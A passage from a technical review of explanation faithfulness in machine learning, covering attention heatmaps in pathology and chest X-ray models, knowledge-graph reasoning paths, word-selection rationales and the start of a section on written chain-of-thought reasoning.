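The standard approach, multiple instance learning, cuts the slide into patches and treats them as a "bag" with a single label, so nobody has to label individual patches. In the simplest case, the bag is positive if at least one patch contains cancer. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) wanted a model to classify the bag and find the patches responsible. Earlier methods that scored each patch separately gave a map, but the patch scores tended to be inaccurate. Merging the patches' vectors first gave better classifications, but the usual ways of merging them, taking the average or the maximum, gave no map.

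Their model gives each patch's vector h_k an attention weight a_k and classifies the weighted sum Σ a_k h_k, just as the text classifiers in earlier sections did with words. The encoder processes each patch separately, unlike the recurrent networks of 2019, so a patch's vector contains no information from its neighbours. This removes one cause of misleading heatmaps, although later transformer-based designs bring it back.

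Ilse and colleagues argued that in a positive bag, high weights should ideally go to the positive patches, which would make the weights a "proxy" for patch scores. Training doesn't enforce this, because it uses only the bag's label. They tested the model on 100 images of colon tissue with 22,444 labelled cell nuclei. An image was positive if it contained nuclei of epithelial cells, from which colon cancer originates. The model learned only from the image labels, yet its heatmap for an example image largely matched the epithelial patches. The model also classified images better than the best model without attention, with an AUC of 0.968 against 0.940. The heatmap is evidence only of plausibility, because the team did not remove patches to see whether the prediction changed.

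*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) describes two current uses of such maps. Researchers use them to check that a model relies on biology and not on something like differences in staining, and to discover unknown signs of disease, such as a tissue pattern that predicts survival. An unfaithful map could hide a model's reliance on staining, or lead biologists to study a pattern the model never used. The paper also warns of confirmation bias, because people tend to interpret a heatmap to fit their expectations.

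### What the map leaves out

In 2022, Javed, Juyal and colleagues at the company PathAI explained in *Additive MIL* why attention weights are a poor guide to a patch's role. A patch with a low weight can still matter, partly because its contribution also depends on its content. Low-weight patches can also matter together because there are so many of them. If a slide has 10,000 patches and the top ten have weights of 0.03 each, the other 9,990 hold 70% of the total weight.

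A non-linear classifier can also make a patch with a small weight decisive. In an invented example, two patches both have a content value of 1, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The classifier outputs the amount by which their weighted sum exceeds 0.95, or 0 if it doesn't. The output is 0.05, and removing either patch's term reduces it to 0. The prediction therefore depends equally on both patches, even though one has nine times the weight of the other.

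An attention heatmap can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, because attention weights are never negative. Some benign tissue looks like cancer, and a model may give it a high weight because it helps to rule cancer out. On the heatmap, that region looks the same as a tumour. If the possible labels are benign, suspicious and malignant, the map also doesn't show which of them a bright patch favours. *Beyond attention* (2023) addresses this by combining each patch's weight with a prediction score for that patch. In prostate tissue, the method showed that the regions predicting a poor outcome tended not to coincide with the tumour, so a doctor who assumed that bright areas were cancer would have misread such a map.

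Attention heatmaps have a further problem on slides without any tumour. The weights must still sum to 1, and a common way of displaying them, (a − min)/(max − min), always gives the top patch full brightness. The map therefore runs from the darkest to the brightest colour even if all the weights lie between 0.0009 and 0.0011. Attention heatmaps in *DTFD-MIL* (2022) show strong false-positive regions on tumour-free lymph node slides. Most of these regions disappeared when the researchers instead derived a probability of cancer for each patch from the same kind of model.

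Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, try to screen out false alarms with a significance test. The test compares a high-attention patch with a similar patch of normal tissue and corrects for using the model's attention weights to choose which patch to test. A significant result suggests that the tissue is unusual, but not that the model's diagnosis depended on it.

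### Additive patch models

As a remedy, Javed and colleagues proposed swapping two steps. The standard model adds up the weighted vectors and then classifies the sum, ψ(Σ a_k h_k). Their additive model applies the classifier to each weighted vector and then adds up the results, Σ ψ(a_k h_k), so each patch contributes an exact amount, positive or negative, to the score for each class.

With the change, AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.846 on CAMELYON16, a set of lymph node slides with and without spread of breast cancer, and stayed within 0.005 of the original on lung and kidney tumours. The team then compared two maps from the same additive model, one of contributions and one of attention weights, with a pathologist's outlines of the tumours. The contributions scored 0.42 and the attention weights 0.36 on AUPRC, a measure that is 1 when every tumour patch ranks above every non-tumour patch.

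The contributions also helped to explain errors. The model called one benign slide malignant, and the attention map did not show why. The contribution map highlighted germinal centres, which are normal structures in lymph nodes, and the model made the same mistake on several other slides.

As in RETAIN, the contributions are exact only while the attention weights stay fixed, so they don't exactly predict the score for a slide with a patch deleted.

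In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) objected that an additive heatmap still shows a doctor where to look but not what the model found there. Their model selects the patches with the most attention and predicts from a weighted sum of named tissue features in those patches alone. The names need checking, because the model that matched images to names gave patches of fat high scores for "fibrous tissue", and the team had to ask a pathologist to filter out such mismatches.

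### Removing the highlighted patches

Removal tests show more directly than comparisons with a pathologist's outlines whether a model relies on the patches it gives the most attention. *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) reports such tests on nine model designs and nine datasets. Keeping only the high-attention patches lowered the average F1 score by 0.078, while removing them changed it by only 0.033. The patches were therefore not fully sufficient for the models' predictions and hardly necessary.

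Redundancy accounts for part of the second result. On BRACS, a set of breast tissue slides, Li and Su looked for small groups of patches that, used alone, preserved the predicted class and lowered its probability by at most 0.05. About 73% of the slides had at least two such groups with no patch in common. A tumour often covers many patches, so a model can still detect it after the brightest ones are removed.

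This objection applies less to a comparison of several rankings from the same model, as with the text classifiers of 2019. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues compared six explanation methods on ten datasets. They removed patches from each slide twice, once starting with the highest scores and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two prediction curves, which should be large for a faithful map. Attention maps were unfaithful in almost all cases. Three post-hoc methods did consistently better, including integrated gradients and a simple method that runs the model on each patch alone and records the prediction.

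Some evidence is more favorable. In tests described in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology* (2024), researchers altered patches in slides with a particular label, so they knew which misleading cue a model could exploit. The attention maps generally highlighted the relevant regions, though less reliably for some types and numbers of cues. A planted cue may be an easy case, much like the few telltale words in the diabetes records of 2019. In *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, researchers edited real tissue patches given to models that detect the spread of breast cancer, and found that attention maps often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction.

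The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends using attention maps for quick visual inspection and confirming the findings with higher-resolution methods or expert annotations. Expert annotations can show that a bright region contains tumour, but not that the model relied on it.

### CAR-MIL and a second attention map

In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) keep attention as the explanation but train the model to produce two maps. The first is the usual attention map, and the second, called counterfactual, comes from another small attention module that uses the same patch vectors and final classifier. The counterfactual map is meant to show how a modest shift of attention would undermine the prediction.

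The training loss is

L = L_cls + α L_diff + λ L_div

L_cls is the usual classification error of the first branch. L_diff is small when switching from the first map to the second lowers the score of the correct class more than the scores of the other classes. L_div penalizes differences between the two sets of attention scores before softmax. The L1 version measures the average size of the differences, and the cosine version measures the angle between the two lists of scores. The constants α and λ weight the last two terms.

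The loss falls as the second map lowers the correct class's score relative to the other classes, whether or not the prediction changes. Suppose the first of two classes is correct, and the classes score 2 and 0 with the first map and −1 and 1 with the second. The differences are 3 and −1, L_diff is about 0.018, and the prediction changes. If the scores are instead 5 and 0 with the first map and 2 and 1 with the second, the differences and the loss are the same, but both maps lead to the first class.

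Chraki and colleagues first tested the maps on bags of handwritten digits, where the rule behind each label determines which digits support it and which oppose it. In one task, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. In the other, the class depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. The table gives AUPRC, from 0 to 100, for finding supporting digits, followed by the average for supporting and opposing digits.

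| Source of the scores | Consecutive digits, supporting | Consecutive digits, both | 8s and 9s, supporting | 8s and 9s, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Standard model, one image at a time | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Additive model, contributions | 66.7 | 67.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| CAR-MIL, two attention maps | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

The largest gain, from 53.1 to 89.7, comes entirely from opposing evidence, since the two models tie on supporting digits in that task. The standard model has no map of opposing evidence, so the team counted its lowest attention weights as opposition. The poor result is unsurprising, because irrelevant digits can also have low weights. The second row gives a tougher comparison, in which the unmodified standard model, run on one image at a time, reached 87.7, only two points behind CAR-MIL.

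These scores also measure a map's agreement with the rule behind the labels, which is not quite the same as its faithfulness to the model. On consecutive digits, the standard model classified bags less well than CAR-MIL (an AUC of 85.7 against 94.1), so its map may have scored lower partly because the model had not fully learned the rule.

On tissue slides, the benefits were smaller. The cosine version of CAR-MIL raised AUC from 74.0 to 78.1 for predicting a gene mutation in lung tumours, and balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) from 38.2 to 43.1 on BRACS. The lung gain is uncertain because results varied by about four points between runs. On the three easier datasets, CAR-MIL gained about one point or less. The cosine version was slightly worse than the standard model at ranking tumour patches on CAMELYON16, with an AUPRC of 91.7 against 93.2, while the L1 version reached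 94.8.

In a removal test, CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily as the team removed the highest-ranked patches, while the standard model's confidence changed irregularly. The ranking used the difference between CAR-MIL's two maps, so the test supports using the two maps together, not the first map alone.

On BRACS, the first and second maps were clearly opposed in the L1 version, with a correlation of −0.67. In the cosine version, the correlation averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.63, so the two maps could be similar in one case and opposed in another. A doctor therefore could not assume that the second map always shows the evidence against the diagnosis.

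### Chest X-rays and models that answer in words

Newer medical systems include vision-language models, which can answer questions such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart. A heatmap of the model's attention to the image may accompany the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) audited such heatmaps in *Attention Without Grounding*, focusing on Google's medical model MedGemma-4B. They examined the original model and two fine-tuned versions, one with changes to five layers and one with changes to all 34.

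To measure which parts of an image mattered, researchers divided each X-ray into a 16 by 16 grid, covered each of the 256 patches in turn with grey, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They then measured how well the ranking of patches by this fall correlated with the ranking by attention. PadChest and VinDr-CXR are two public collections of X-rays.

| Version of MedGemma | Correlation on PadChest | Correlation on VinDr-CXR |
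|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.098 | +0.061 |
| Five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | +0.061 |
| All layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | +0.053 |

All six values are close to zero, so the heatmap is almost no help in identifying which patches the answer depends on. The sign changes on the other dataset, so the negative values on PadChest don't show that the model systematically gives less attention to the evidence. Fine-tuning made the answers more consistent across rephrasings of the question, but the most consistent version had the most negative correlation on PadChest.

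A positive correlation can also mislead. LLaVA-RAD, another vision-language model, reached a correlation of +0.137 on PadChest, but 99.1% of its answers were the same without the image, so its attention correlated with effects that were almost zero.

Other explanation methods did no better on MedGemma. When Sadanandan and Behzadan measured only the size of each patch's effect, ignoring its direction, the correlations for integrated gradients on PadChest were between −0.21 and −0.28, similar to those for raw attention. This may be because covering a single patch misses evidence that several patches share, as the redundant groups on BRACS would suggest.

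The audit also compared heatmaps with radiologists' annotations, which were boxes around the findings in 637 PadChest images and exact outlines in 643 images from a third collection, CheXlocalize. In the original MedGemma, the attention map covered less of the radiologists' boxes (0.037) than of boxes that the researchers shifted or placed at random (0.042 to 0.052). On CheXlocalize, no method put more than 22% of a vision-language model's heatmap inside the outline.

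To check that the tests could detect a good map, the researchers included two older image classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. They produced the classifiers' maps with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that uses gradients to find the regions that raise the score of a chosen class. Both classifiers passed the localization tests because their maps matched the outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did.

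The contrast between the classifiers' maps and MedGemma's is smaller than it sounds. The brightest point of the map fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases for one of the classifiers, compared with 42.9% for raw attention in the fully fine-tuned MedGemma and 7.2% in the original. The occlusion correlations cover only the vision-language models, so they don't show whether the classifiers' maps are any better at identifying the regions that affect a model's output. The occlusion test is therefore the main evidence against MedGemma's heatmaps. CheXagent, a specialist model that exposes no usable attention, did depend on the annotated regions in VinDr-CXR, so a model can use the right part of an image even when it provides no attention heatmap.

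### When the choice of test changes the verdict

A removal test has to replace the removed part with something. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the choice of replacement matters. Their transformer sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in order of importance according to each of several maps, and measured the area under the model's confidence curve. A lower area is better because it means confidence fell sooner.

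They removed patches by painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the scan's lowest intensity, or blocking them inside the transformer's attention layers so that they played no part in the computation. HiResCAM in the table is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Blocked in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
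| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM is clearly better than a random order when patches are blocked, but looks no better when they are filled with black. The black fill was darker than anything in the test scans, so the unnatural input probably lowered the model's confidence whichever patches were missing. Poolpol and colleagues consider blocking the most principled option because it leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

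Whether attention beats Grad-CAM depends on how Grad-CAM is used. With blocked patches, attention from the last layer scored 0.407 (lower is better), well ahead of random (0.512) but behind Grad-CAM (0.336). Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, whereas attention gives one map for all of them. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened to 0.475, behind attention. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from making maps for specific classes. Such maps are useful to a doctor who asks why the model called a scan malignant, and attention can't provide them.

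The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the study covers one task and one design, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to stronger models. The results also changed with the fill, which could also be true of other studies, including the chest X-ray audit with its grey patches. Sadanandan and Behzadan did try other fills, and none produced a positive correlation.

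## Whether graph paths and selected words explain the answer, 2018 to 2026

A path through a knowledge graph is more plausible as an explanation of an answer than a heatmap is. In a system such as MINERVA, the path ends at the answer, so a last link that led elsewhere would have given a different answer. Selected words are plausible for a similar reason, since the predictor receives nothing else. But both kinds of explanation cover only the end of the computation. They do not show why a neural network chose those links or words earlier on.

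### What a path leaves out

The policy in *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* represents each link by joining two vectors, one for its relation and one for the entity it leads to. A small network produces another vector from the relation asked about, the current entity and a summary of the walk so far. The policy compares this vector with each link's vector and turns the results into probabilities of following each link. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping* (Lin, Socher and Xiong, 2018) uses a closely related policy with 200 numbers for each entity and 200 for each relation, so every comparison involves 400 numbers that nobody can interpret.

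The path records only which link the agent followed. The agent may have chosen that link because its relation fits the question, or because the entity it leads to resembles frequent answers to such questions, and the path looks the same in both cases. The path also omits the rejected links, so a reader can't tell a choice made with probability 0.95 from one made with probability 0.30.

### Right answers by irrelevant routes

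An agent can also reach the right answer by a spurious path, one that has nothing to do with the question. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the question is where Barack Obama was born. The agent goes from Obama to John McCain by "endorsed by", from McCain to the United States by "lives in", and then backwards along "located in" to Hawaii. The answer is right, so the agent earns the full reward, even though the same kinds of link would lead equally well to any other state.

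Training can then reinforce the mistake. Suppose one sound path and nine spurious ones lead to the right answer, and an untrained agent is equally likely to take each. Nine times out of ten, the agent earns its first reward on a spurious path. The update makes the agent more likely to take that path again and earn more rewards for it. Lin and colleagues note that spurious paths usually outnumber correct ones, and that entities with very many links make the problem worse.

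They proposed two changes to training. Reward shaping mainly addresses a different fault, which is that real knowledge graphs lack many true facts, so an agent may reach a correct answer and earn nothing. The new reward is

R = R_b + (1 − R_b) f(s, r, e)

where R_b is the old reward of 1 or 0, and f is another model's estimate, from learned vectors, that relation r holds between the starting entity s and the end point e. A correct answer that is missing from the graph might now earn 0.7 instead of 0. But f doesn't depend on the route, so a sound path and a spurious path to the same entity still earn the same reward.

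The other change, action dropout, targets spurious paths directly. Like Ekar's training, it hides random links at each step so that the agent can't keep repeating the first route that worked. If three links have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the method hides the first, the other two rise to about 0.67 and 0.33. On FB15K-237, the full system scored 38.2 on mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, multiplied here by 100. The score was 35.1 without reward shaping and 31.0 without action dropout.

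Hiding links at random may lead the agent to sound paths, but it doesn't favour them. *GMH* (2020) makes this objection and proposes keeping links with higher scores more often. But the model produces these scores, so the method can favour sound paths only if the model already tends to score them higher. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of different paths the agent tried, but not whether the final paths made sense.

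Some training questions have no sound path to the answer. *RANGER* (2026) describes an agent that learns by recovering facts after the system hides the direct link. If the graph contains no other evidence for a fact, the agent can't infer it, and any path it takes to the hidden answer is spurious. The learning curves suggested that only a fairly small share of training questions could teach the agent anything.

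### When several paths support one answer

Even a sound path may be only part of the support for an answer. Suppose two paths with probabilities of 0.18 and 0.15 lead to the same product, and the system displays the more probable one. How much the displayed path matters depends on how the system ranks products. The reward of 0.80 in the last row of the table is invented.

| Ranking rule | Product's score | Share from the displayed path | Score without that path |
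|---|---|---|---|
| Add the probabilities | 0.33 | 55% | 0.15 |
| Use the highest probability | 0.18 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Use a reward for the end point | 0.80 | None in particular | 0.80 |

If a system adds the probabilities, the displayed path leaves out 45% of the product's support. MINERVA, which ranks entities by path probability, doesn't appear to do this, and Lin and colleagues explicitly use the highest probability among an entity's paths. When only the highest probability counts, the displayed path supplies the whole score, but the product may not need that path to stay ahead. Without it, the product would still score 0.15 from the other path, which is enough to beat a best rival at 0.12 but not one at 0.16.

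PGPR, the recommender by Xian and colleagues, ranks products without using the path, as in the last row. It found an average of 1.4 to 2.0 paths for each product it reached, depending on the dataset. Xian and colleagues suggest showing more than one path to users who want details. This would show the other routes to the product, but not why it ranked above another product.

### What people think of the paths

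In *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (2021), Lv, Cao and colleagues had people label the reasoning paths and found more than 60% of them unreasonable. One model correctly answered that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes, but its path ran through Los Angeles. That path reaches the right answer because many people in the graph were born and died in Los Angeles, and natural causes are the most common manner of death.

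To compare systems, the team built a graph of 15,817 entities from Wikidata and collected about 16 million paths of up to three links between the entities in its test facts. That was too many to judge, so the team removed the entity names and kept only the sequences of relations, which left 96,019 rules. For each of the 15,458 most promising rules, annotators judged up to ten real paths as reasonable (1 point), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0), and the rule's score was the average. A rule inferring that a film's cast includes the producer's spouse scored 0, even though the example answers were right. A rule inferring that a musician plays the guitar from the occupation "guitarist" scored well.

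The table shows some of the results, all multiplied by 100. NeuralLP and AnyBURL learn general rules instead of training an agent to walk the graph. MultiHop is the system by Lin and colleagues, and RuleGuider is a version of it that also rewards the agent for following rules found by AnyBURL. The overall score is the share of questions for which a system finds a path to the right answer, multiplied by the average score of those paths.

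| System | Right answer ranked first | Path to right answer found | Average path score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralLP | 19.0 | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| AnyBURL | 45.9 | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| MINERVA | 37.5 | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| MultiHop | 41.8 | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 |
| RuleGuider | 38.8 | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| Best available path | – | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

A system that always picked the most reasonable path in the graph would average only 63.4 (last row), so the graph often lacks a good reason for a true fact. The walking agents scored about half that, so they also often took a poor path when a better one existed.

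MultiHop's paths were hardly more reasonable than MINERVA's. Two other versions of MultiHop, which use different vectors for reward shaping, averaged 27.0 and 28.8, about the same as MINERVA's 28.1. The changes to training helped the agent find correct answers more often, but these results show little sign that they removed spurious paths.

AnyBURL did better on both accuracy and path quality. It also lets a reader see why one answer ranked above another, which the scores don't measure and a MINERVA path doesn't show. Each of its rules has a confidence value, roughly the share of cases in the training data where the rule gave a true answer, and AnyBURL ranks answers by the confidence of their best rule. The benchmark may favour AnyBURL somewhat, because Lv and colleagues gave low default scores to rules that AnyBURL had not found or had rated very low. When annotators instead judged a sample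 of 300 paths from each system directly, AnyBURL's lead over RuleGuider shrank from 7.4 to 5.8 points.

These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. MINERVA does follow the unreasonable paths it shows, so an engineer who sees the route through Los Angeles learns that the model relies on a coincidence. Showing a more sensible path would be an improvement only if the model also reached its answer differently.

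The same caution applies to measures of path quality in recommender systems. Researchers have scored paths by how recent the user's linked purchase is, how popular the shared entity is and how varied the explanations are. They improved these scores without making the recommendations worse, partly by adjusting the output after the model had run. If this adjustment can replace one path to a product with another based on a more recent purchase, the displayed path shows a connection to the product but may have played no part in selecting it.

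### Paths with invented links

An agent that walks through a graph can only follow links that exist, but a language model that writes a path can invent them. Such a model learns from sequences of entities and relations as if they were sentences, and predicts each item from those before it. Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2023) tested PLM, an existing recommender of this type, in *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph*. Only 6% of its three-link paths for films, and 10% of those for music, consisted entirely of real links. An invented link might, for example, list Johnny Depp as an actor in *Interstellar*.

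Their own system, PEARLM, prevents this with constrained decoding. Before the model picks the next item, the system rules out every item that would not continue a real path in the graph. The table compares the two systems on film recommendations, with NDCG again measuring the quality of the ranking.

| System | NDCG, unconstrained | NDCG, constrained | Real paths, unconstrained | Real paths, constrained |
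|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM | 0.27 | 0.27 | 6% | 100% |
| PEARLM | 0.45 | 0.44 | 11% | 100% |

Balloccu and colleagues call a path faithful if all its links exist in the graph, which is different from being faithful to the model's computation. The recommendations scored about as well on NDCG with mostly false paths as with true ones, so the truth of the links can't have mattered much to recommendation quality. This raises doubts about whether the paths are faithful to the computation, but the comparison doesn't show whether each user received the same films in both cases.

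Users often miss invented links. In a survey of 164 people, unwarned participants detected 33.3% of the false explanations and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the accurate ones. Those warned about possible errors did worse, detecting 13.3% of the false explanations and wrongly flagging 22.0% of the accurate ones. Unwarned participants also rated the false paths as more transparent than a simple "because you watched" message (2.00 against 1.66 on a 1-to-3 scale), although they trusted the false paths less.

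### Language models trained to reason over graphs

In newer systems, a large language model replaces the small policy network. Several use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of outputs for one question and compares their rewards. Each output's score is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group average. If four outputs get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first two outputs more likely and the other two less likely. If all four get the same reward, the scores are 0 and the model learns nothing, which is why *KG-Hopper* (2026) drops easy one-link questions after an initial phase.

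Each value applies to every token in the output, so when a text mentions an irrelevant link but ends with the right answer, the mention of that link is reinforced too. This is the spurious path problem again, and most recent remedies add a reward for the path itself.

In *Explore-on-Graph*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) first train a model to imitate reasoning texts written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reward it for correct answers, and finally add a path reward. This reward is the share of links in a reference path whose three parts (subject, relation and object) all appear somewhere in the model's reasoning text. For datasets without reference paths, they search the graph for every short route from the question to the answer and have Gemini discard routes that don't fit the question. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 86.6% of the questions correctly on CWQ,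 a set of complex questions, compared with 74.1% for GPT-5 given the same questions and graphs.

The path reward checks only whether the right words appear, so a high reward is weak evidence that the model used the link. If the graph links Google to Carol by "employee", the sentence "Carol is not an employee of Google" would still receive the full reward. A model could also decide on the answer first and mention the expected links afterwards.

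Other systems share this weakness. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) rewards overlap between the reasoning and the entities on the reference path, but only when the answer is correct. The model can still earn credit for naming relevant entities that played no part in reaching a correct answer. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) also derives part of its reward from a reference path. *KG-Reasoner* (2026) uses a language model with 70 billion parameters to score the reasoning, but that model can assess only the written text.

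A model can become more accurate without getting better at explaining its answers. *PertReason* (2026) covers models that predict how cells respond to interventions and explain the biological mechanism. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy, but the share of correct mechanism links in the explanations stayed nearly the same, and correct answers with wrong explanations remained common.

### Answers that depart from the path

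Also unlike MINERVA, a language model often writes its answer separately after searching the graph, so the answer doesn't have to be where the path ends. *The Path Matters* (Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this with small language models that had no special training for the task. In the plain version, the model picks one link at a time and its final position is the answer. In the search version, the model prunes candidate links, keeps the most promising path and then writes an answer in its own words. The table gives the percentage of correct results on 1,504 questions.

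| Model | Plain walk, end point | Search, end point | Search, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72.8 | 28.9 | 41.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 89.4 | 30.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.4 | 54.7 | 70.0 |

In the search version, the written answer was correct 12 to 18 percentage points more often than the end point of the path. So for at least that share of questions, the model gave a correct answer that was not the end point of its path. Some of these answers may have appeared earlier on the path, but others probably came from the model's training. A user given the path as the reason for such an answer would be misled. The plain walk avoids this mismatch and was also more accurate here, though the two versions used different prompts.

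Hernandez and colleagues also compared each path with a reference path by counting the links that had to be added, removed or replaced to make them match. Higher accuracy didn't always come with better paths. After seeing one worked example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 35.1% of the questions correctly instead of 25.7%, but its paths were slightly further from the references (2.23 changes on average instead of 2.17). Paths from the best model, Ministral, needed only 0.36 changes. Those from a program given the right answers, which took the shortest route to one, needed 1.67, so Ministral was evidently following the question and not just finding a route to a likely answer.

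Removing part of a path tests its effect on the answer more directly than comparing the path with a reference path. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) describes a system that deletes single entities, links or sections of a path from the material given to a language model and records which answer the model selects. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the deleted part, found the same evidence elsewhere in the graph or learned the answer in training.

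### When the choice of words carries the answer

One weakness of models that select words before predicting is that the selector, which reads the full text, can infer the label itself and encode it in the words it selects. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then get the label from the position of the selected word alone. Selecting a comma for negative texts and a full stop for positive ones would work just as well.

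Such a code passes the usual tests, because the selected word is sufficient for the prediction and a rationale can't be shorter than one word. The length and switching penalties that Lei and colleagues used even favour it. The penalty is 0.0021 for the phrase "waste of time" and only 0.0015 for a single comma, so the comma is the better choice if the predictor is right in both cases.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether trained models could be using such codes. They had a separate classifier guess the model's decision from only the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without the words. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses. FRESH, a later method, trains the selector and the predictor one after the other.

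| Dataset | Chance | Method of Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| SST | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |

The patterns clearly contain information about the decision, especially when the selector and predictor learn together, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this doesn't prove the predictor uses it. The patterns may also arise simply because positive and negative reviews state their verdicts in different places. A further test makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because it found that selecting words made even trivial features more informative. A classifier that used only the length of the text and counts of capital letters and punctuation marks correctly predicted the decision on IMDB reviews 51.2% of the time from the full text, but 57.8% of the time from the words chosen by the method of Lei and colleagues.

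A selector can also mislead without any code. In an invented example from the same paper, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", which often appears in negative reviews in its training data, and passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor also classifies the review as negative, and the explanation looks reasonable. But the decision had already been made in the selector, and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse it.

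### Attempts to prevent hidden codes

Yu and colleagues added a third model, a second predictor that receives only the words the selector left out. Training rewards the selector when this predictor does badly, which encourages the selector to include every informative word. If the selector picks only a comma, the evidence remains in the leftover text, where the second predictor can use it.

They tested this on beer reviews, and also tested a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then chooses words to support it. Such a selector should be more accurate but also more likely to use a code. The table shows the models' accuracy when they selected 10% of the text, and the percentage of selected words that human annotators had also marked. A model that read the full text was 87.6% accurate.

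| Model | Accuracy | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Lei and colleagues | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| With the third player | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Selector that predicts first | 87.1 | 68.4 |
| Selector that predicts first, with the third player | 86.2 | 85.7 |

The third player restored most of the agreement that the more accurate selector had lost. On a harder set of reviews about appearance alone, it also made the label harder to predict from the leftover words, lowering a classifier's accuracy from 85.8% to 73.6%. That is still far above chance, which is about 50%, so a good deal of evidence remained outside the rationale. This may be partly because the selection was limited to about eight words, which can't include every clue in a repetitive review.

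Jacovi and Goldberg proposed having the predictor decide from the full text first. The selector then picks supporting words, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and accuracy doesn't suffer. They also trained the predictor on randomly masked inputs so that it could handle incomplete text. But the predictor is no longer guaranteed to have used only the selected words. It may have based its decision on other parts of the text, even though the selected words are enough to support the answer, and many different selections could pass the check.

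*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) argues that the selector can create a false link between trivial patterns and labels even in a clean dataset, by choosing different patterns for different labels. To detect this, the method trains a second selector, the attacker, to find words in a negative text that make the predictor answer "positive", and vice versa. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can find one in almost any negative text. The attack should fail if the predictor relies on words that occur only in positive texts. Training then teaches the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as noise that favours neither label.

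However, a successful attack doesn't always expose a code. In a positive review containing "not disappointed", the attacker can reverse the prediction by selecting only "disappointed", a word that is real evidence in other reviews. Training the predictor to treat that selection as noise could weaken its response to the word in reviews whose writers were disappointed.

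## Written reasoning as an explanation and what it leaves out, 2022 to 2026

Written reasoning can include any reason that can be put into words, and readers can follow it without a heatmap or graph. But the model still processes the whole question when it generates its answer, so the answer can depend on things that are missing from the written reasoning.

### From a prompt to a training method

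Written reasoning began as a way to get better answers. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models did much better on complex problems if they wrote out intermediate steps first. A few worked examples in the prompt could get a model to do this. Researchers soon treated the steps as an explanation too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning also presented it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

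Developers now train models to write such reasoning without examples in the prompt. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe this training in terms that also fit word selectors and graph walkers. The policy is the language model, the state is the question plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. If the reward depends only on the outcome, it is 0 for every token before the last, when the whole response receives a single score.

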